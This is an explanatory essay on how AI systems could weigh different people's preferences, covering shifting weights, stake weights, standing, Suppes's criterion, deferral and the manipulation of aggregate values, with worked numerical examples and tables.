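The political objection is that nobody able to build an impartially benevolent AI has an incentive to do so. Companies have to raise money and obey local governments, so a system meant to serve humanity would probably end up serving its creators. It would also concentrate enormous power, and central planning may take far more computation than letting people decide for themselves. These are strong reasons not to put one AI in charge of the world, but much weaker reasons to reject equal weights in a system with a narrow job, such as setting a city's library hours.

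The foundational objection, which bears more directly on weights, is that expected-utility theory does not justify any particular comparison of different people's gains and losses. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that some comparisons are easy, such as one person's severe illness against another's inconvenience from wearing a mask. But they doubt that people will ever agree on a single scale for all consequences.

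Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have people negotiate norms for each kind of AI system. Drivers and pedestrians can agree that self-driving cars should follow the rules of the road without agreeing on much else. If people can't reach an agreement, they can each use a separate system, provided these systems do little harm to others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest that a system could follow the norms people *would* agree to. But this requires weights again, because the terms that drivers and pedestrians would agree to depend on how much bargaining power we assume each group has.

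### Weights that follow people's predictions

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) considers people who build an AI system together and agree in advance on how it should act. When these people have different beliefs, fixed weights can be inefficient, meaning that some other policy would look better to all of them.

In their example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 20 from half the cake and 30 from all of it. Neither cares what colour it is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this to an even split. No fixed weights lead to this policy. If neither person has more than twice the other's weight, the robot can always split the cake. Otherwise,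 it always gives the whole cake to the person with more weight.

To find an efficient policy, we maximise a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's expected utilities, using each person's own beliefs to calculate their expectation. The robot can decide separately what to do with each colour of cake. The part of the sum that concerns a red cake is

w₁ × P₁(red) × U₁ + w₂ × P₂(red) × U₂,

where w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights, P₁(red) and P₂(red) are the probabilities that Alice and Bob gave to a red cake, and U₁ and U₂ are the utilities they get from the way the robot divides it. Once the robot sees a red cake, it acts as if Alice's weight were w₁ × P₁(red) and Bob's were w₂ × P₂(red).

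Suppose two people start with equal weights, and one gives an event a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.3. If the event happens, the ratio of their new weights is 0.9 to 0.3, or 3 to 1. If it does not happen, the ratio is 0.1 to 0.7, so the second person counts seven times as much as the first. These changes multiply, so if the first person is right by the same margin three times in a row, the ratio becomes 27 to 1. When people have the same beliefs, their weights never change, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

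### Would people accept shifting weights?

Alice and Bob both have reason to accept the bet before they see the cake. Critch and Russell hope that policies like this will make shared systems more attractive, so that two countries might share a powerful AI instead of racing to build their own.

The policy works only if people stick to the agreement, and the loser may feel differently about it afterwards. The policy also leaves Alice and Bob worse off in total, though both expect to gain. Together they expect 54 units, but they will get 30 whatever the colour of the cake, and an even split would have given them 40. Anyone who adds up their utilities using a single set of probabilities will therefore prefer the split, whatever those probabilities are.

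In an interview with Filan (2020), Critch saw a trade-off between being fair to people with worse information and getting everyone to cooperate in the first place, and did not present the result as a recommendation. Critch described a guest who agrees to record a podcast without knowing that the recording software violates users' privacy, while the host knows that it does. Both like the plan at first, but the guest likes it only because of a mistaken belief. An AI system that ran indefinitely would settle a small bet like this at every step, and people with worse information would gradually lose influence.

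Filan suggested that people already tolerate the stock market, which also rewards those who know more. Critch doubted this and mentioned the Occupy Wall Street protests. The cases also differ in that an investor who forecasts badly loses money, while someone who forecasts badly under this policy has less say in everything the system does afterwards, perhaps including decisions about their own health. Two companies with good lawyers might accept that, but it is hard to see why the public should, especially since children and many others would never have agreed to the bet.

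A less drastic option is to keep the weights fixed and use the most accurate probabilities available. A commenter on the forum post points out that an advanced AI could make better forecasts than anyone else. It would then have to respect unanimous preferences only if people would still agree after learning what the AI knows. With equal weights, the robot would split the cake. But people who do not trust its forecasts may refuse to take part, which is the problem Critch and Russell wanted to solve.

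### Giving more weight to people with more at stake

AI systems often affect some people much more than others. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) therefore doubt that these systems should always satisfy anonymity. They add that a system could satisfy it by ignoring everyone.

Equal weights can also go wrong in one of their examples, a chatbot that helps secondary school students choose university courses. The education authorities, parents' associations and eight educational institutions all state preferences about its answers, and each institution wants to feature prominently. If these ten parties had equal weights, the institutions would have 80 per cent of the total. The students probably have the most at stake, but they are not among the ten and appear only as the people asking questions.

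As with votes, the case for stake weights is strongest when developers collect choices between two answers. If people instead report how much each option is worth to them, adding weights can backfire. A comment on the forum post gives the example of an AI that doubles Bob's weight for prostate cancer, which mainly affects men, and Alice's weight for breast cancer, which mainly affects women.

| | Value to Alice | Value to Bob | Plain total | Total with doubled weights |
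|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cure for prostate cancer | 10 | 100 | 110 | 10 + 200 = 210 |
| Cure for breast cancer | 15 | 150 | 165 | 30 + 150 = 180 |

The AI chooses the cure for prostate cancer, although Alice and Bob both prefer the cure for breast cancer. This can't happen if each person's weight is positive and stays the same for all the options in a choice.

To set stake weights, a developer has to estimate who will gain or lose from a system, how likely each gain or loss is, and how large it would be. Suppose a stricter setting on a program that screens job applications would save 50 managers some work, worth 1 unit to each, but would wrongly reject 1 per cent of 10,000 applicants. Each rejected applicant would lose 5 units. An applicant's expected stake is 0.05 units, but the applicants together have 500 units at stake and the managers have 50. Developers who consulted only the program's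 users would hear only from managers. They would also miss the applicants if they recruited the individuals with the largest expected stakes, because each manager's is 20 times as large as an applicant's.

The first estimates would be rough. Developers could improve them by running the program alongside human recruiters, finding out which applicants it wrongly rejected, and asking such applicants how much a rejection harms them. Another reason to consult the people a system might harm, according to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, is that these people often know more about the harm than others do. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that advocacy groups or regulators could represent members of the public who lack technical knowledge.

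Bachmann and colleagues also want the public to approve each use of a system separately. This makes sense for stake weights too, since an estimate made for hiring would be of little use to a bank that adapted the system to assess loan applications. They think the weights should be set democratically, for instance by a council advised by experts. That would stop developers from choosing the weights alone, although someone would still have to decide who sits on the council and how much each member's vote counts.

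### Whose views count?

Even careful estimates of stakes can leave people out. Baum calls the question of whose views count *standing*. Suppose a self-driving car learns how fast to drive from its passengers. They get shorter journeys, while everyone else has to live with the extra pollution. In one study that Baum cites, a self-driving car's energy efficiency varied by 13 per cent depending on its programming, which would make a large difference across all the world's cars. Changing how much weight each passenger's views get would not solve this problem, because the car learns only from its passengers.

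Children under 15 make up about a quarter of the world's population, and developers may leave them out too. Their parents will often look after their interests, but future generations have no such representatives, even though they may vastly outnumber the people alive today. Baum also considers farm animals, which robots already manage in some places, and AI systems themselves. If each AI system had a vote, its owner might be able to make enough copies to outvote humanity. Developers would have to choose who speaks for future people and animals.

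Developers must also decide how to find out what people value, and different methods give different answers. Baum mentions a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses. The rates ranged from −6 per cent, which makes the future more important than the present, to infinity, which makes the future worthless. If an environmentalist drives fast, a car will learn different values from their driving than from their answers to a questionnaire. Extrapolating people's views does not avoid this problem, because the result could depend on whether the AI models people thinking alone or discussing things together, and for how long.

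An AI system can't settle all this by asking everyone, because someone must first decide who counts as "everyone". Baum compares this to women's suffrage, which in the United States and elsewhere depended on the votes of men. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, likewise argue that developers who consult the public instead of adopting a moral theory still make moral choices when they decide whom to ask, how to ask them and how to combine the answers, and that these choices can be harder to notice.

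### Acting only where reasonable weights agree

A cautious system could avoid some disputes by acting only when every reasonable set of weights gives the same answer. Suppes's criterion applies this test to impartial rules. Suppose an AI system is choosing among three schedules for a nurse's visits to three patients. The table shows each patient's welfare under each schedule.

| Schedule | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | From worst off to best off |
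|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 8 | 2, 5, 8 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4, 4, 4 |
| C | 7 | 1 | 3 | 1, 3, 7 |

Suppes's criterion ranks A above C but does not rank B against either. The system can therefore rule out C but can't choose between A and B. The plain sum favours A by 15 to 12, while maximin favours B.

How much the system can decide depends on which weights count as reasonable.

| Reasonable weights | Pairs ranked | Schedules left |
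|---|---|---|
| Any positive personal weights | None | A, B and C |
| Any positive rank weights | A over C | A and B |
| Personal weights, with nobody counting more than twice as much as anyone else | A over B | A and C |
| Equal weights only | All three | A |

In the third row, A beats B by 17 to 16 even if patient 1 counts double. But with the same weights C beats A by 18 to 17, so C is still a possibility. Someone has to choose the range of reasonable weights, which is also an ethical judgement.

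Baum and Slavkovik discuss what a machine could do when no option is morally permissible. It could choose the least objectionable option, ask for outside input or defer the decision. A system that can't rank its options could ask, defer or choose at random.

If the nurse's system requests help, people only need to decide whether it is worth making the worst-off patient 2 units worse off to make the other two 1 and 4 units better off. This is easier than choosing a full set of weights, though people may still disagree about it.

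Deferring works best when a delay does little harm. If the patients are already on schedule C, waiting keeps them on a schedule that is worse than A by every impartial rule that satisfies the Pareto principle. But if the system switches them to A while it waits, patient 1 loses 5 units.

A coin toss between A and B is quick and favours neither. But a system that tosses a coin for every unranked pair could switch from A to B one month and from B to C the next, ending up with a schedule it would never have chosen over A. To avoid this, it has to keep a record of the options it has already given up.

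Bachmann and colleagues also propose a test that needs no weights. Evaluators compare a system's answer with the one it would have given without information about anyone's preferences. If everyone likes the answer given without that information at least as much, and someone likes it more, the system is using people's preferences badly.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, consider an AI system that makes social decisions such as setting tax rates. Ideally, the system would maximise expected social welfare over time, using an anonymous function such as average utility or the utility of the worst off. They prove that a nearly optimal policy exists if the system can predict the effects of its actions well enough, but this requires extreme accuracy. Suppose welfare in each period counts 90 per cent as much as in the period before, and the policy may fall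 short of the best one by at most 10 per cent of the possible range of welfare. If an event's true probability is 50 per cent, the system's prediction can be wrong by only about 0.025 percentage points.

They therefore also define a *safe* policy, which only has to avoid actions that might lead to a state so bad that even the best later decisions would be unsatisfactory. People who disagree about weights may still agree about many such disasters. But a safe policy needs a welfare function and a definition of "satisfactory", and it does not help to choose between A and B if both are satisfactory.

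### Can people manipulate the result?

Seth Baum (2024) warns in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that people can change what an AI system learns by changing whose values it counts or the values themselves. Designers could ask loaded questions, or group people in ways that favour their own side, as politicians do when they redraw electoral districts. Outsiders could hack the system, spread propaganda or stop their rivals from taking part.

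The most extreme method is to kill people with opposing values. If designers tell an AI to follow the values of everyone alive, it will learn only from the survivors. Baum argues that past violence has a similar effect. Indigenous peoples tend to care more than others about nonhumans and future generations, and genocide has greatly reduced their share of the world's population.

Different weighting rules are vulnerable to different kinds of manipulation. Adding or removing people can change an equal-weight sum, while stake weights give people a reason to exaggerate their stakes. Under Critch and Russell's policy, someone who hides information can gain influence if others make worse predictions as a result. If a system acts only when everyone agrees, a single fake participant can stop it from acting.

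Baum points out that not all influence of this kind is bad, since teaching ethics also changes people's values. But designers can't use society's current values to decide which influences are acceptable, because people who have gone through forced "re-education" may approve of it. Designers need a separate ethical standard, or they must give up deriving an AI system's values from society's.

### What has been tried?

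In 2024 Baum wrote that few AI systems based on society's combined values were in use, and that these were mainly for research. The table shows how far several proposals have been developed.

| Proposal | Status |
|---|---|
| Pool people's choices between answers | Standard practice in training language models |
| Let the public help write the principles for a chatbot (*collective constitutional AI*) | Researchers have tried this, but Bachmann and colleagues note that it comes with no formal guarantees |
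| Adjust a recommender system's suggestions using several ideas of fairness | Researchers have built a system that does this, but experts choose the ideas instead of the public |
| Shift weights towards people whose predictions come true | A theorem; by 2020 Critch had seen scattered interest but no sustained follow-up |
| Test whether chatbots respond properly to the preferences of everyone they affect | A proposal by Bachmann and colleagues, who have not yet applied it to a real system |
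| Let an AI system make government decisions under a safe policy | A mathematical proposal by Berdoz and Wattenhofer |

Weidinger and colleagues had people choose a principle for an AI assistant without knowing their own position. The experiment tested what people consider fair, not a way of combining their preferences. Stake weights are also at an early stage. Bachmann and colleagues leave open how to identify the people a system affects and decide how much each should count.
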